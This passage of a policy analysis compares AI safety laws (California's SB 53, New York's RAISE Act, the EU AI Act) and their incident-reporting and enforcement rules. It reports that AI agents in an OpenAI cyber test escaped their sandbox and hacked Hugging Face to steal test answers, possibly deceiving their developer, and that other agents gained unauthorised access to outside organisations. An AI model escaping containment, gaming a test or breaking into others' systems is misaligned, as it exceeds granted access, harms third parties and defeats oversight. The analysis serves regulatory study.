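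SB 53 also allows for later alignment with standards by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), these recommendations should reflect technological developments and widely accepted national and international standards. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model directly. Under the final law, the legislature has to pass an amendment, which is slower, and the recommendations do not cover the definition of a reportable incident.

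Under the other provision, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and breaking that rule counts as a violation of California's. The provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework.

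### Federal attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that kept them.

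An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so SB 53 began to apply on 1 January 2026 as planned. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) still treated it as existing law. A national rule would spare developers from following several state laws, and SB 53's clause on federal equivalents shows that California is ready to accept one for incident reporting. A federal ban on state laws without a national rule would remove developers' duties under those laws without replacing them.

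### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

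Arnold and Llerena found that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically. The states reached this common definition in less than a year by copying, without a standards committee. This weakens the claim that states will produce incompatible rules unless they wait for a common text. Copying also means that any fault in the Californian definition now exists in three states.

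### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 exposed such a fault. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in a computing environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found an unknown software flaw and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

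It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report this under the state laws. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, though the agents may only have used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

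A law should not require a company to establish that a model was deceptive or that the risk had grown before it has to report, because a regulator often needs the report to find that out. Even when a company must report, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators the power to adjust the categories and to investigate.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach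 of fundamental-rights law. DLA Piper (2025) criticises many of these terms as undefined or vague.

OpenAI seems to read the Act's incident-reporting rules narrowly. In September, outside security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The company maintained that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the Commission confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The company also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Neither omission was necessarily illegal, because the Act does not specify how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

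A legislature could improve the wording without an international standard, by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to someone else's computer without permission. This rule needs no scientific threshold, and it would have covered the Hugging Face attack whether or not the model had deceived anyone. It would not help with incidents the company fails to notice, because a regulator depends on outside researchers and whistleblowers to learn of those.

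### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the European duties for the first year, because its power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, whereas the exemption for older high-risk systems does not expire.

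The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if these fail. Results were mixed in the first year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, takes them as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted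 to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none at all. The duty to publish this summary is among the easiest to understand of all the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission had supplied a form, which companies can fill in without a test method. The poor response suggests that companies also neglect duties for reasons other than a missing standard, such as commercial secrecy or the year in which nobody could fine them.

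In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the first known targets as OpenAI, which had received a request about Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which had received one because a recent model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act regulates models on the European market, while at least one of the OpenAI models was unreleased.

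So far, European enforcement has mostly consisted of asking companies questions. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. This is still stronger than Britain's voluntary system, under which a company would face no fine for refusing to answer.

Staffing may limit how much the Commission can enforce. In July it presented a new enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A law that lets every company choose its own method needs more supervisors than one with a common test, because somebody has to read each framework and judge whether it makes sense. The AI Office has also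 opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), which should bring in some information with little staff effort.

### Companies that set their own limits

Critics object that a law of this kind lets companies set the standards they are judged by. The objection is stronger against California's law than the EU's. Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office can reject a framework as too lax. In California the Attorney General can act if a company fails to publish a framework, breaks it or makes misleading claims about it, but cannot demand a stricter one, so a developer that promised very little and kept its promise would comply.

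Companies have lowered their own limits before. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. SB 53 permits such changes as long as the company publishes and justifies them, which lets critics see and respond to them.

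The fines are too small to change this calculation much. For a company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros, the European maximum is 600 million euros. California's maximum is 1 million dollars per violation, whatever the company's size. If keeping a promise delayed a release by a week and cost 5 million dollars (an invented figure), a company that cared only about money would break the promise even if it was certain to pay California's maximum fine for doing so. Most developers also care about their reputation and lawsuits, in which a broken public promise would be useful evidence.

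A company that writes its own rules can also benefit from writing them vaguely. The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. A regulator could remove much of the advantage of vague wording by reading ambiguous promises as an ordinary reader would. Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because SB 53 had turned a published company policy into a legal duty.

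California's legislators deliberately accepted some of this vagueness. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year. The final law dropped both requirements. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The lack of a standard was not a good reason to drop the audits, because an auditor could still have checked whether a company followed its own framework.

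The European code is more detailed, but it also needs interpretation. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the Commission published the report on Commitment 8 because companies needed clearer guidance on who should be responsible for what. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist. This is a reasonable way to make a vague duty more precise, and it is faster than writing a standard from scratch, but developers had to work without the checklist for those fifteen months.

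### How far the texts diverge

Companies often warn that early laws will subject them to conflicting demands. The main differences between the European and American texts are as follows.

| Subject | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that brings a model under the strictest duties | more than 10²⁵ operations | more than 10²⁶ | more than 10²⁶ |
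| Safety framework | goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | public, with redactions | public, with redactions |
| Theft of a model's weights | report within 5 days | report only if it leads to death or injury | as in California |
| Deadline for other incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

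The laws differ a good deal, but a company can comply with all of them at once because none forbids what another requires. A developer that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet each deadline. It could write one framework that covers the European list of risks, publish it in California and New York, and send the full version to EU regulators. The laws would conflict if, for instance, one required a company to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret, but the permitted redactions make that unlikely.

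The rules differ most in what companies must report. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, the code would require a report within five days, while the Californian and New York definitions would not cover the theft. California is stricter about models that a company uses only internally, and requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, by default every three months. These differences leave gaps in protection more than they burden companies, and each jurisdiction could close its own gap by copying a clause from the other.

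Complying in several places still costs money, because the forms, definitions and authorities differ and lawyers have to follow every amendment. But companies seem able to manage it by adapting work they already do. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its existing safety, security and transparency practices matched the European code. For these laws, then, *K*, the cost of aligning an early rule with a later standard in the first section's model of waiting, should be low. A new standard would mostly require developers to rewrite a framework they already have to revise regularly. The cost would be higher if the standard demanded tests they had never run, but a company that had waited for the standard would have to run those tests too.
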